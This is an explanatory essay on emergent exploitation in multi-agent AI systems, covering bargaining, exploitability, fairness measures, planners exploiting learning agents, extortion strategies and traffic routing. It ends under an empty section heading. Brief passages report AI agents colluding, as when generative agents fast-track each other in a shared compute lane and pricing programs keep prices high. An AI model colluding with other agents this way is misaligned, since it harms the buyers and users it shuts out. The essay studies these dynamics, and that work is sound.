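# Emergent exploitation and unfair outcomes in multi-agent AI systems

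## What counts as exploitation among interacting agents

Multi-agent AI systems are groups of programs that act in a shared setting, where each program's result depends on what the others do. Examples include cars that choose routes through the same streets and trading programs that negotiate for their owners. Some of these systems settle into patterns in which a few participants gain at the expense of the rest, although nobody instructed any program to produce them. Researchers often call this exploitation, but they use the word for quite different findings. It can refer, for example, to a detour that saves one driver two minutes and delays another by three, or to a hard bargain that leaves both sides richer than before.

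### Agents, payoffs and equilibrium

An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses between actions: a program, a person, a firm. Its payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves it, such as money earned or minutes saved. A strategy is its full plan of action, which may include chance (a player of rock-paper-scissors can choose each hand with probability one third). A set of strategies, one for each agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could raise its own payoff by switching strategy while all the others kept theirs. Every finite game has at least one. Ganzfried (2026) explains in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* that a computer can find one quickly for two players with exactly opposed interests, but that nobody knows an efficient general method for more players or for interests that partly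 overlap. A Nash equilibrium is stable, but its payoffs may be unequal or undeserved.

An optimising agent computes the best action from a model of the situation and the other agents, while a learning agent changes its behaviour in response to past payoffs and may have no model. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Herrmann and Abel, 2025) describes the goal as finding optimal decision policies for two or more artificial agents. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Finding optimal policies is difficult because each learner is part of the others' environment, so the best reply keeps changing as they learn. For example, a route that was fast last week slows down once other learners discover it.

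Learning therefore need not end in equilibrium. Ganzfried compares two standard methods, fictitious play (each player responds as well as it can to the others' average past behaviour) and counterfactual regret minimization (each player shifts towards actions that would have earned it more in past rounds). Both converge to a Nash equilibrium when two players with opposed interests train against each other. Neither is guaranteed to do so with three or more players, and in a small three-player poker game the regret-based method did very well for several hundred rounds of training and then got markedly worse. Payoffs alone therefore don't reveal whether a learner that does badly in a simulation is stuck in an equilibrium that is bad for it or has not settled yet.

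### What makes an outcome emergent

An outcome is emergent when it results from the interaction of agents and none of them was instructed to produce it or had it as a stated aim. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which covers only failures that nobody could predict from any single agent in isolation. In one of its 15 scenarios, agents built on generative models compete for a limited fast lane of cheap computing time, and an agent can pay a fee to guarantee its priority. Without being told to, two agents could end up fast-tracking each other while the others waited. But the experimenters had provided the guarantee and given each agent its own objective, so only the way the agents used the guarantee was emergent.

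Exploitation does not require malice. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) defines a multi-agent failure as a case in which an agent that can do well in some circumstances damages its own outcome because of what other agents do. The definition applies whether or not anyone meant harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' incentives. A failure to cooperate is called miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ, while collusion is cooperation between agents that should compete. Exploitation is not a separate category in this scheme. It can result from conflict, when a stronger party gets its way, or from collusion, when sellers' pricing programs keep prices high at buyers' expense.

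### Three meanings of exploitation

To exploit someone, in the moral sense, is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) distinguishes this from exploiting a weakness in a chess opponent's defence, which nobody condemns. Philosophers dispute most other aspects of exploitation, and among interacting agents the word can stand for three separate claims.

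A claim that one party has harmed another has to specify the baseline for comparison, because the choice of baseline can change whether there is any harm. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* gives the example of a shop that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after a blizzard. A customer who values the shovel at more than $30 is better off buying it than going without, but she is $15 worse off than if she had bought it at the fair price of $15.

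The shovel example is also a case of what the philosopher Alan Wertheimer called mutually advantageous exploitation, in which both sides gain but one takes an unfairly large share of a gain they could only make together. Philosophers have given this kind the most attention because it is the most puzzling. Harmful exploitation usually involves fraud or coercion, which are wrong in themselves. It is much harder to explain why it is wrong to gain from a deal that the other side agreed to and benefits from.

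Agents may also shift a loss to people outside their interaction. Two delivery fleets that coordinate their routes might both save time while slowing the drivers around them. Strictly, this is also harm against a baseline, but the victims never agreed to anything, and an observer who looks only at the two fleets' payoffs will miss them. Theories of exploitation are less helpful here because, as Ferguson and Vrousalis remark in *Exploitation and the social economy*, the standard accounts simplify exploitation to a relation between two people.

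A one-sided gain is not enough to make an interaction exploitative. A driver who follows another car's taillights through dense fog benefits from the car ahead without making its driver worse off, which Joel Feinberg called harmless parasitism.

Emergent outcomes raise the question of whether exploitation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether someone can exploit another by mistake, but it allows that American schools may have been exploitative when they drew on highly qualified women who were shut out of law and medicine, even if nobody aimed at that benefit. If so, a multi-agent system could be exploitative even if nobody instructed its agents to exploit. Who gains can also be unclear, because a program's payoff is a number in its code. When the program acts for a person or a firm, the gain or loss is theirs. In a pure simulation it belongs to nobody,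 and "exploitation" describes a pattern in the numbers.

### One trade at two prices

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $60 for an item and the seller would accept as little as $40. The surplus, or total gain from the trade, is $20. At a price of $50, each side gains $10. At $58, the seller gains $18 and the buyer $2, so the seller takes 90% of the surplus. Neither side is harmed compared with not trading, since both still gain. Whether the $58 price is unfair depends on what the buyer was entitled to, and there are several possible standards for deciding that.

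The simplest standard is that a fair trade divides the surplus equally. The $58 price is unfair by that standard, but applying it elsewhere gives odd results. A hiker lost in the desert might pay $1,000 for a bottle of water that the seller values at close to nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the surplus, so an equal-split rule would mean that she exploited the seller.

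The Nash bargaining solution, which is distinct from the Nash equilibrium, selects the price that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If both sides value each dollar alike, the product here is (60 − p) × (p − 40), which is 100 at $50 and 36 at $58. But the formula takes the parties' limits as given, however they arose. Suppose thieves empty a traveller's hotel room and she has to sell her phone at once. The only buyer she can find would pay up to $200, and she would now accept as little as $100, though with more time she might have got as much as $1,000. The Nash solution is $150. The theft has drastically worsened her outside option (what she gets if there is no agreement), and the formula sets a lower price as a result.

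Wertheimer's test compares the price paid with the price the good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, free of undue pressure and gaps in information. If that market price is also $58, the seller takes no special advantage of this buyer, but if it is $45, she has overpaid by $13. The 90% figure is irrelevant to this test. Critics of this test also argue that acquiring information takes time and money, so a seller who knows more is not always cheating, and that a buyer who pays extra for a sandwich because she forgot her lunch has no complaint.

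Another view is that nothing is wrong with the $58 price. Guzmán and Munger (2019), in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, express this as the principle of non-worseness. It holds that because each party has the right not to trade at all, it cannot be immoral for them to benefit one another by trading. They think a just exchange has to balance this principle against whether the exchange is truly voluntary. Need alone does not invalidate consent. For example, a doctor who charges a reasonable fee for life-saving surgery does not exploit the patient, even though the patient could hardly refuse.

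Huang and colleagues list an AI version of the $58 price among their risks and call it information asymmetry exploitation. An agent with information about its counterpart's constraints uses it to anchor its offers and extract as much surplus as it can. An experiment can measure a lopsided split, but calling the split unfair also assumes that the agent should not have used the information. That assumption is plausible if the agent obtained the buyer's limit by deception and less so if it made a good guess.

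### Exploitability

Computer scientists who study games use "exploitability" to mean the gain available from a best response to a fixed strategy, which is easy to mistake for a measure of exploitation. In rock-paper-scissors with one point at stake per round, a player might throw rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points per round. The rock-heavy strategy therefore has an exploitability of 0.25, while mixing the three hands evenly has an exploitability of zero.

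To score a whole set of strategies, researchers measure how much each player could gain by deviating alone, then combine these gains in different ways. Ganzfried takes the largest gain, while *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) uses the average over players. If the rock-heavy player faces an opponent who currently mixes evenly, the pair scores 0.25 by the largest gain and 0.125 by the average, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

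On either convention, exploitability is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and an equilibrium can divide the gains very unequally. Suppose the buyer and the seller each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If both write $58, the buyer would lose the trade and her $2 gain by writing less, and would pay more by writing more. The seller would lose the trade by writing more and receive less by writing less. Exploitability is therefore zero, although the seller gets 90% of the surplus. Exploitability is also zero at any other shared price between $40 and $60. The rock-heavy player, by contrast, is exploitable but loses nothing on average as long as the opponent keeps mixing evenly.

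### Measuring how evenly outcomes fall

Studies of multi-agent systems often report fairness as a number, using several common measures. An allocation is envy-free if no agent values another agent's share more than its own. Another measure is the payoff of the worst-off agent. The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference between payoffs over all ordered pairs of agents (including each agent paired with itself), divided by twice the mean payoff. It is 0 when all payoffs are equal and approaches 1 when one agent in a large group has nearly everything. The standard deviation of payoffs is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean.

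Suppose agents A, B and C share 12 hours of computing time. An hour is worth 2 points each to A and B, and 1 point to C.

| Hours (A, B, C) | Payoffs | Envy-free? | Worst-off payoff | Gini | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 8, 8, 4 | yes | 4 | 0.13 | 1.89 |
| 3, 3, 6 | 6, 6, 6 | no | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 (half the time idle) | 4, 4, 2 | yes | 2 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

Equal hours are envy-free because no agent can prefer a share identical to its own. Equal payoffs do better on the other three measures, but A and B would each prefer C's six hours to their own three. In the last row, half the capacity is wasted and every payoff halves, including that of the worst-off agent. The Gini coefficient stays the same, but the standard deviation halves, so a study that reports only the standard deviation could present the waste as progress towards fairness.

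These measures also don't account for how the shares came about. With equal hours, C receives the lowest payoff because it gets less out of each hour, and neither A nor B has done anything to it. A high Gini coefficient in a simulation is evidence of inequality, but showing exploitation also requires a baseline or a premise about what each agent was due.

### Inherent or designable

When a simulation produces exploitation in one of the three senses, with the baseline stated, it is still an open question whether the result was inevitable or whether different design choices would have prevented it. One view, which has a forerunner in the economist John Roemer's theory of exploitation, is that unequal positions are the cause, because agents with more property, better information or better outside options will gain at the expense of weaker ones simply by pursuing their own interests. Others hold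 that the rules of the interaction and the objectives designers give the agents determine who gains, so changing them can change the result. A more sceptical view is that a simulation shows only what can happen under its own assumptions, and that only evidence from real markets and roads can establish how often it happens there.

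## The view that unequal positions produce exploitation

The argument that unequal positions produce exploitation relies mostly on mathematical models rather than observed markets. Models of bargaining and production show how unequal resources can lead to exploitation, and newer results show how an agent that plans can profit from one that only learns.

### Bargaining from unequal outside options

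Suppose Ann and Ben can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it. Without an agreement, Ann gets $10 and Ben gets $50. These outside options total $60, so agreeing creates a surplus of $40. If Ann receives x dollars, she gains x − 10 and Ben gains 50 − x. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product (x − 10)(50 − x), which peaks halfway between 10 and 50, so Ann gets $30 and Ben gets $70. When both sides value each dollar alike, each receives its outside option plus half of the surplus.

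Ann and Ben both gain $20 by agreeing, so the bargain is fair by the equal-split standard, although Ben leaves with more than twice as much. The $40 gap between them existed before they bargained. Anyone who calls the result exploitation has to object to the outside options themselves, for instance because Ben helped make Ann's so poor. Under the formula, Ben benefits from worsening Ann's outside option. If he can cut it from $10 to nothing, the surplus rises from $40 to $50 and his share of the $100 rises from $70 to $75.

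A weighted version of the solution adds bargaining power by maximizing (x − 10)^a × (50 − x)^(1 − a), where Ann's weight a lies between 0 and 1. Ann then gets 10 + 40a dollars. With a weight of 1/4 she gets $20 and Ben gets $80, so he takes three quarters of the surplus. The weight could stand for patience, allies or skill (a more capable language-model negotiator might have a higher one), but it is an input that the formula leaves unexplained. Anyone who gives one side a higher weight is therefore assuming part of the inequality that the model produces.

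### Roemer's corn economy

In 1982 John Roemer showed that exploitation can arise in a competitive market where nobody has any bargaining power. *The Dynamics of Exploitation and Class in Accumulation Economies* (Cogliano, Veneziani and Yoshihara, 2014) builds on a version of his model with a single good, which can be thought of as corn. With one set of values used in the paper, two bushels of seed and one day's work produce four bushels. Two of these replace the seed, so a day's work adds two bushels, and each bushel contains half a day's labour. All the agents have the same preferences and know the same technique. They want to accumulate as much as possible after consuming a fixed amount of corn per day worked, and they may work with their own seed, hire others or work for a wage. An agent is exploited if she works more than the labour contained in the corn her income could buy, and an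 exploiter if she works less.

Suppose ten people can each work one day, and one of them owns all the seed, ten bushels. The seed is enough to employ five days' labour, but the other nine have nine days to sell. They compete for the work until the wage falls to the consumption norm, half a bushel per day. Ten bushels of seed and five days' work then produce 20 bushels. Ten of these replace the seed, the workers receive 2.5, and the owner keeps 7.5 without working.

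A worker who does a full day's work earns half a bushel, which contains a quarter of a day's labour. Cogliano and colleagues measure the intensity of exploitation with an index that divides the labour an agent performs by the labour contained in what her income can buy. The worker's index is 4. Someone with two bushels of seed could work for herself, earn two bushels in a day and have an index of 1. The workers accept half a bushel because they have no seed of their own, though nobody has forced or deceived them.

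Roemer also proposed a test that uses withdrawal from the economy as a baseline. A group is exploited if it would do better by leaving with its per-head share of the transferable assets, and if the people left behind would do worse. In the corn economy, each worker would leave with one bushel of seed, work for half a day and earn one bushel. In the market, the nine workers share five days' work and 2.5 bushels, so each works slightly more than half a day for about 0.28 bushels. The workers count as exploited because they would work less and earn more than three times as much by withdrawing, while the owner would go from earning 7.5 bushels without working to earning one bushel for half a day's work.

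The test assumes that people are due an equal share of the assets. It would count an owner as an exploiter whether she had stolen her ten bushels or saved them while her neighbours ate theirs. Roemer accepted that unequal property is what matters morally in exploitation, so a reader who thinks some unequal property is fair will reject some of the test's results. The argument doesn't require hired labour. *The Dynamics of International Exploitation* (Cogliano, Veneziani and Yoshihara, 2022) applies it to lending between countries, treating wealthy lenders as exploiters of poor borrowers.

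### Whether exploitation lasts as wealth grows

Roemer derived his results for a single period, but saving can change the starting conditions for later periods. Cogliano and colleagues therefore simulated 100 agents over 50 periods, with wealth distributed roughly as in the United States. The richest agent began with 40% of the capital, and between 50 and 70 agents had none.

In the basic simulation, technology and population stayed the same. The owners reinvested their profits until there was more capital than the available workers could use. Labour then became scarce, the profit rate fell to zero and every agent's index moved to 1. Exploitation disappeared without any redistribution of wealth. In the corn economy, the equivalent would be a wage of two bushels per day.

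A second simulation let capitalists adopt labour-saving techniques whenever the profit rate was about to fall below 1%. Each new technique reduced the demand for workers, which kept some unemployed and restored profits. Exploitation eased as capital accumulated and intensified again with the next innovation, in cycles that continued until the run ended. Cogliano, Veneziani and Yoshihara (2018) found similar cycles among workers with unequal skills. The 2014 simulation also let the consumption norm rise, which raised the wage from 0.3 to almost 93 units of the good per unit of labour. By the end the workers were much richer than at the start but still exploited in Roemer's sense, because they were getting less than the labour they put in. Someone who takes the workers' own past as the baseline would find no harm.

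The third simulation assumed full employment and set wages by weighted Nash bargaining. Each agent's weight combined its share of the capital with the size of the group of agents who had the same wealth, which represented class solidarity. When only capital counted, the wage stayed at the minimum for all 50 periods and the exploited share of the population kept growing, partly because the population rose from 100 to 32,485 and every new agent started with no property. When group size made up at least half of the weight, the propertyless majority obtained a wage that eliminated profits from the first period. When it made up only 0.2%, there were profits for a while, but they still disappeared permanently by period 15.

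The run in which only capital counted also shows how a summary measure can mislead. The Gini coefficient of the exploitation index fell over time because the exploited majority had become so large that most agents had the same high score. A falling coefficient would normally suggest progress.

Unequal property was therefore necessary for exploitation to appear in these models, but not enough to make it last. *The Dynamics of Exploitation and Inequality in Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (Galanis, Veneziani and Yoshihara, 2018) reaches the same conclusion. This weakens the view that unequal positions alone produce exploitation. The bargaining runs started from the same distribution of wealth and ended with either mass exploitation or none, depending on how the modellers turned wealth and numbers into power.

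### Selling to a buyer that learns

Agents can also differ in foresight. An agent that plans can take advantage of one that only learns, even if both own the same amount. The results on this concern no-regret learners. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action in hindsight, and a learning rule has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Some rules achieve this for any sequence of payoffs, which makes them attractive for programs that must act in unfamiliar settings.

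Many of these rules are mean-based, which roughly means that they choose whichever action has done best so far. More exactly, in a game of T rounds, a mean-based rule picks an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff trails another's by more than γT, where γ is a small number that shrinks towards zero as T grows. Several standard methods are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which keeps shifting probability towards actions that have done well.

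Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, show how a seller can profit from this habit. In their example, a seller offers the same buyer one item per round. Each round, the item is worth $0.25 to the buyer with probability 1/2, $0.50 with probability 1/4 and $1 with probability 1/4. The seller knows these probabilities but not the value in any given round. A fixed price of $0.25, $0.50 or $1 brings in an average of $0.25 per round, or $300 over 1,200 rounds, and no other fixed price does better.

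Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges $1 for the other 600. The buyer's program can only take the item or decline it, and it keeps a separate running total for each value:

- When the item is worth $1, taking it never loses money, so the program always takes it.
- When the item is worth $0.50, taking it gains $0.50 per round in the first half and loses $0.50 per round in the second. The total only gets back to zero at the very end, so the program keeps buying.
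- When the item is worth $0.25, taking it gains about $75 over the first half and then loses $0.75 each time. The total runs out at around round 800, and the program stops buying at this value.

The seller earns $200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the program always buys, and another $200 in the last 400 rounds, when it buys half the time. The total of $400 is a third more than any fixed price could bring in. The program has no regret by the usual definition. With a value of $0.50, for example, it ends with zero, the same as if it had always declined. But it would have been $75 ahead if it had stopped buying when the price went up.

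Whether the buyer has been harmed depends on the baseline. The program gains $150 overall. It would have gained $300 at a fixed price of $0.25, $150 at $0.50 and nothing at $1, and the seller has no reason to prefer any of these prices. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller who offers a larger menu of bids can collect nearly the full value of the item to the buyer, about $600 in this example. The buyer then gets the item in almost every round but gains almost nothing overall. The seller can do this without knowing how likely each of the buyer's values is.

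The seller can take the full value only from a buyer that is willing to bid more than the item is worth to it. A buyer that never overbids is safer, but the seller can still exploit it by setting a minimum bid of $0.50 for the first 400 rounds and $0.25 after that, which earns $350. When the item is worth $1, the buyer keeps bidding $0.50 to the end, because its early wins keep the running total for that bid ahead of the total for the lower bid.

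Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer who keeps paying $1 for something worth $0.50 can't tell whether the high prices are temporary or permanent, so the mistake is obvious only to someone who knows the seller's plan. They also cite evidence that most advertisers' bids on the search engine Bing are consistent with no-regret learning. This makes the model relevant, but it doesn't show that those advertisers used mean-based rules or that anybody took advantage of them. A later paper, *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023), presents an auction that takes the full expected value from several mean-based buyers at once.

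### Beating the Stackelberg value

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the question from auctions to any two-player game with a finite number of actions. An optimiser, which plans ahead, plays the same game many times against a learner. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could get by publicly committing to a strategy first and letting the other side choose its best reply. This value is never lower than the optimiser's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, and it is often higher. Under mild conditions, an optimiser can get at least about this much per round from any no-regret learner, so planning ahead is itself an advantage.

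An optimiser can sometimes get more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner. Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, in which each cell gives the optimiser's payoff and then the learner's, and s is a very small positive number.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser plays Top | 0, s | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimiser plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

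The optimiser gets 2 if it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the optimiser commits to playing Bottom more than half of the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the optimiser gets −2. If it plays Bottom half of the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average, whatever the learner does. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose that the optimiser plays Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest. In the first half, the learner settles on Left, which earns it slightly more than zero per round, while the running total for Middle falls to −500. When the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left starts to lose a point per round and its total soon drops below zero. Middle is now the best reply, but its total needs the whole second half to return to zero. Right has a total of zero throughout, so the learner plays Right, and the optimiser collects 2 points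 per round for nearly 500 rounds, finishing with almost 1,000 points, or about 1 per round over the whole game.

The learner finishes with about zero points, as it would have if the optimiser had committed to its Stackelberg strategy, so the optimiser's extra points don't reduce the learner's score. The learner's loss is the roughly 500 points it could have earned by switching to Middle halfway through. Beating the Stackelberg value is thus evidence that the optimiser has steered the learner, but showing harm requires examining the learner's payoff separately.

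The planner's advantage is also less secure when there are more learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game in which a planner facing two no-regret learners gets less than its Stackelberg value. The Stackelberg value assumes that the followers play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, which learners need not do.

### Steering a matching market

Foresight can also benefit agents in markets without prices. In a two-sided matching market, one group proposes partnerships and the other accepts or rejects them, as when workers apply to employers. A matching is stable if no worker and employer would both rather have each other than their current partners. Several stable matchings can exist, and they can favour different sides. Suppose worker 1 prefers employer A and worker 2 prefers employer B, while A prefers worker 2 and B prefers worker 1. Giving both workers their first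 choice is stable because neither worker wants to move, and giving both employers their first choice is stable because neither employer wants to switch workers.

*Trial-and-Error Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (Shah, Ferguson and Marden, 2024) studies agents who discover their own preferences only by trying partners out. A contented proposer usually returns to its current partner but occasionally tries someone else at random. It switches if the new partner is better on both a first and a second try. When the acceptors follow a similarly simple rule, the market spends nearly all its time in stable matchings in the long run, but the rules don't determine whether these favour proposers or acceptors.

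Acceptors who know the proposers' rule can do better by being choosy. Under the alternative rule that Shah and colleagues construct, an acceptor ignores most offers that would improve its position, but is more likely to accept better ones. If all the acceptors do this, and the proposers experiment rarely enough, the market almost always ends up in the stable matching that the acceptors like best. In the example, both workers get their second choice. The split favors the acceptors, but the workers still have partners, so they are no worse off than if they had not taken part. The proof concerns the long run, and Shah and colleagues make no claims about practical use.

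### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that one player of the repeated game can force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) quotes their description of a player who can "enforce a unilateral claim to an unfair share of rewards".

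Call the extorter X and the opponent Y, with average payoffs s_X and s_Y. P is the payoff for mutual defection, which is 1 here. The extorter enforces

s_X − P = k(s_Y − P)

with k greater than 1, so that its gain over mutual defection is k times the opponent's. It only needs to remember the previous round. Its strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round.

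To see why this works, compare whether X cooperates in one round (1 for yes, 0 for no) with its probability of cooperating in the next. Over a long game the differences must average out to zero, because X's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling for ever. X can choose its four probabilities so that the difference after each outcome is proportional to (X's payoff − 1) − k(Y's payoff − 1). The average of that expression must then be zero as well, which is exactly the relation X wants. For k = 3, dividing the expression by 26 gives a workable strategy:

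| Previous round (X, Y) | Payoffs (X, Y) | Value of the expression | Probability that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 ≈ 0.85 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 0.50 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 ≈ 0.27 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that Y always cooperates and X cooperates in a fraction q of the rounds. Y then averages 3q, and X averages 3q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 2q. The relation becomes 4 − 2q = 3(3q − 1), so q = 7/11. X, the extorter, averages about 3.73, and Y averages about 1.91.

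Full cooperation is nevertheless the opponent's best reply. The relation links the two payoffs, so the opponent can raise its own only by raising the extorter's three times as much. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that this reply gives the extorter a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would. Compared with mutual defection, the opponent gains 0.91 and the extorter gains 2.73, but the opponent earns 1.09 less than it would under mutual cooperation. A learner that simply adjusts its behaviour to earn more can end up cooperating fully without noticing that the extorter has set the terms.

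The extorter's advantage depends on the opponent's lack of foresight. As *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) explains, an opponent who understands the strategy faces an ultimatum. It can accept the smaller share, or defect and hold both players' payoffs down until the extorter gives in. Two extorters who meet also do badly. If each enforces a gain three times the other's, both gains must be zero, and each gets 1 point per round.

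People resist extortion more than a simple learner would. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes a laboratory experiment by Hilbe and colleagues in which human subjects cooperated half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, so the generous programs earned more. This looks like punishment, since the subjects gave up money they could have earned by cooperating. But the 2015 paper, whose title states the opposite result, suggests that the subjects may have had too little opportunity to learn, in which case some of them had not discovered that cooperating would earn them more.

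### Learning rules that limit what a planner can take

The main reply to the results on learners is that the victims used weak learning rules. In the game with Left, Middle and Right, the learner had no regret because no single action would have done better over all 1,000 rounds. A stricter standard, swap regret, measures how much more the learner would have earned by switching from each action to another every time it played that action. Replacing Right with Middle would have earned it about 500 points more, so its swap regret was large. Computer scientists know how to convert any no-regret rule into one with no swap regret.

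Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser cannot average more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the optimiser played some mixture of Top and Bottom. Because the learner has no swap regret, Right must be close to a best reply to that mixture. The optimiser could therefore have got about the same payoff by committing to the mixture in advance, and the Stackelberg value is by definition the highest payoff it can get by committing. The same holds for each of the learner's other actions.

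Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection in two simpler cases. If the learner has only two actions, no regret implies no swap regret. If the two payoffs always add up to the same amount, the optimiser can gain only at the learner's expense, and having no regret limits how much the learner can lose.

Braverman and colleagues offer a similar remedy for their buyer. In the example, the buyer kept paying $1 when the item was worth $0.50, although it had already learned to stop when the item was worth $0.25. They construct a rule that also avoids regret for not having acted as if the item were worth less. A seller facing a buyer that uses this rule can do no better than charge the best fixed price in every round.

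Low swap regret is also necessary for general protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learning rule without it, there is some game in which an optimiser can do substantially better than its Stackelberg value. However, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the protection can take effect very slowly, so an optimiser may profit for a long time first. Games with private information or several stages require stronger conditions.

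How much a planner can take from a learner therefore depends partly on the learner's design, which counts against the idea that unequal foresight must lead to exploitation. But the Stackelberg value can be very one-sided. For example, the buyer would pay up to $60 for an item that the seller would sell for $40. If the seller can commit to a price of $59 in every round, a buyer with no swap regret will learn to pay it, because a gain of $1 is better than nothing. The seller then takes 95% of the surplus without manipulating anyone. The workers in the corn economy would gain nothing from a better learning rule, because half a bushel per day is already the best they can get without seed of their own.

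## The view that rules and objectives decide who gains

The seller who charged $59 was able to keep 95% of the surplus because the rules let it commit to a price and didn't let the buyer do the same. If the buyer could commit instead, it could offer $41 in every round, and a seller with no swap regret would learn to accept. The buyer would then get the 95%, although neither side's limits, wealth or skill had changed. Someone decided who names the price, and whoever writes the agents' code decides what they try to maximize. Supporters of this view think that such choices explain much of what is usually attributed to unequal positions, and that anyone who dislikes the result can change them.

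### Designing rules for self-interested agents

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested agents will produce it. The designer usually doesn't know what the agents know and has to expect them to lie when lying benefits them. *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mechanism design from incentive design, which keeps the existing game but changes the players' payoffs.

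Their own method changes what players expect of one another. A coordinator picks a target outcome that scores well on some objective, such as total welfare or a fairness criterion, and gives each player a prediction of how the others will react to that player's choices. Each player then does what is best for itself given the prediction, and together they arrive at the target. The predictions need to be correct only at the target, so a player that tried other actions might find them wrong.

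Many mechanisms charge each agent for the costs it imposes on others. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If three bidders value an item at $60, $50 and $30 and bid honestly, the first wins and pays $50, which is what the item was worth to the bidder who would otherwise have won it. Honest bidding is best whatever the others do, because a bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays.

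The economist Arthur Pigou applied the same idea to roads in 1920. A driver who joins a busy road delays everyone behind her and normally pays nothing for it. The marginal cost of her trip is the extra travel time she causes all the other drivers, and a toll equal to that cost makes her take it into account.

### Two roads across a river

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, simulate a city where 1,000 drivers choose between a short road, A, and a longer road with more capacity, B. If q_A drivers take A and q_B take B, the travel times in minutes are

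t_A = 5(1 + (q_A/500)²)

t_B = 15(1 + (q_B/800)²)

When empty, route A takes 5 minutes and route B takes 15. The drivers in the simulation also have personal tastes, but the drivers in this example are identical and care only about time.

At the user equilibrium, about 755 drivers take A, and every trip takes about 16.4 minutes. If fewer took A, it would be the faster road, and drivers would switch to it until the times were equal again.

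One more car on A adds only about 0.03 minutes to each trip, but it does so for 755 drivers. The marginal cost is the total delay an extra car adds, which is the number of drivers multiplied by the added time per car, or 10(q_A/500)² on A and 30(q_B/800)² on B. At the user equilibrium, this is about 22.8 minutes on A and 2.8 on B. A driver who moved from A to B would therefore save the others 20 minutes in total and add almost nothing to her own trip. She has no reason to move, though, because her trip would not get shorter.

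To reach the system optimum, drivers have to move from road A to road B until a driver's own travel time plus the total delay she adds for other drivers is the same on both roads. This sum is about 26.4 minutes, made up of 12.1 minutes of her own time and 14.3 of added delay on A, and 18.8 and 7.6 on B.

| | Drivers on A | Minutes on A | Drivers on B | Minutes on B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
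| User equilibrium | 755 | 16.4 | 245 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| System optimum | 597 | 12.1 | 403 | 18.8 | 14.8 |

The optimum saves about 26 hours of driving per day in total, but it makes travel times unequal. Compared with the user equilibrium, the 597 drivers on A save 4.3 minutes each and the 403 on B lose 2.4. None of them started with more wealth, information or foresight than the others. The inequality comes entirely from the objective of minimizing total time, so some agents can gain at others' expense even when all start in equal positions. Whether the drivers on B have a complaint depends on who has to take B, how often, and what they get in return.

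Objectives can be just as explicit for autonomous vehicles. In simulations by Jamróz and colleagues, the cars and roads stay the same while the fleet operator's objective changes. The operator minimizes a weighted sum of the fleet's travel time and the human drivers' travel time. With weights of 1 and 0, the fleet is selfish and the operator minimizes only its travel time. With weights of 1 and 1, the operator minimizes everyone's total time, and with 0 and −1, it tries to slow the human drivers down.

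### A toll on the faster road

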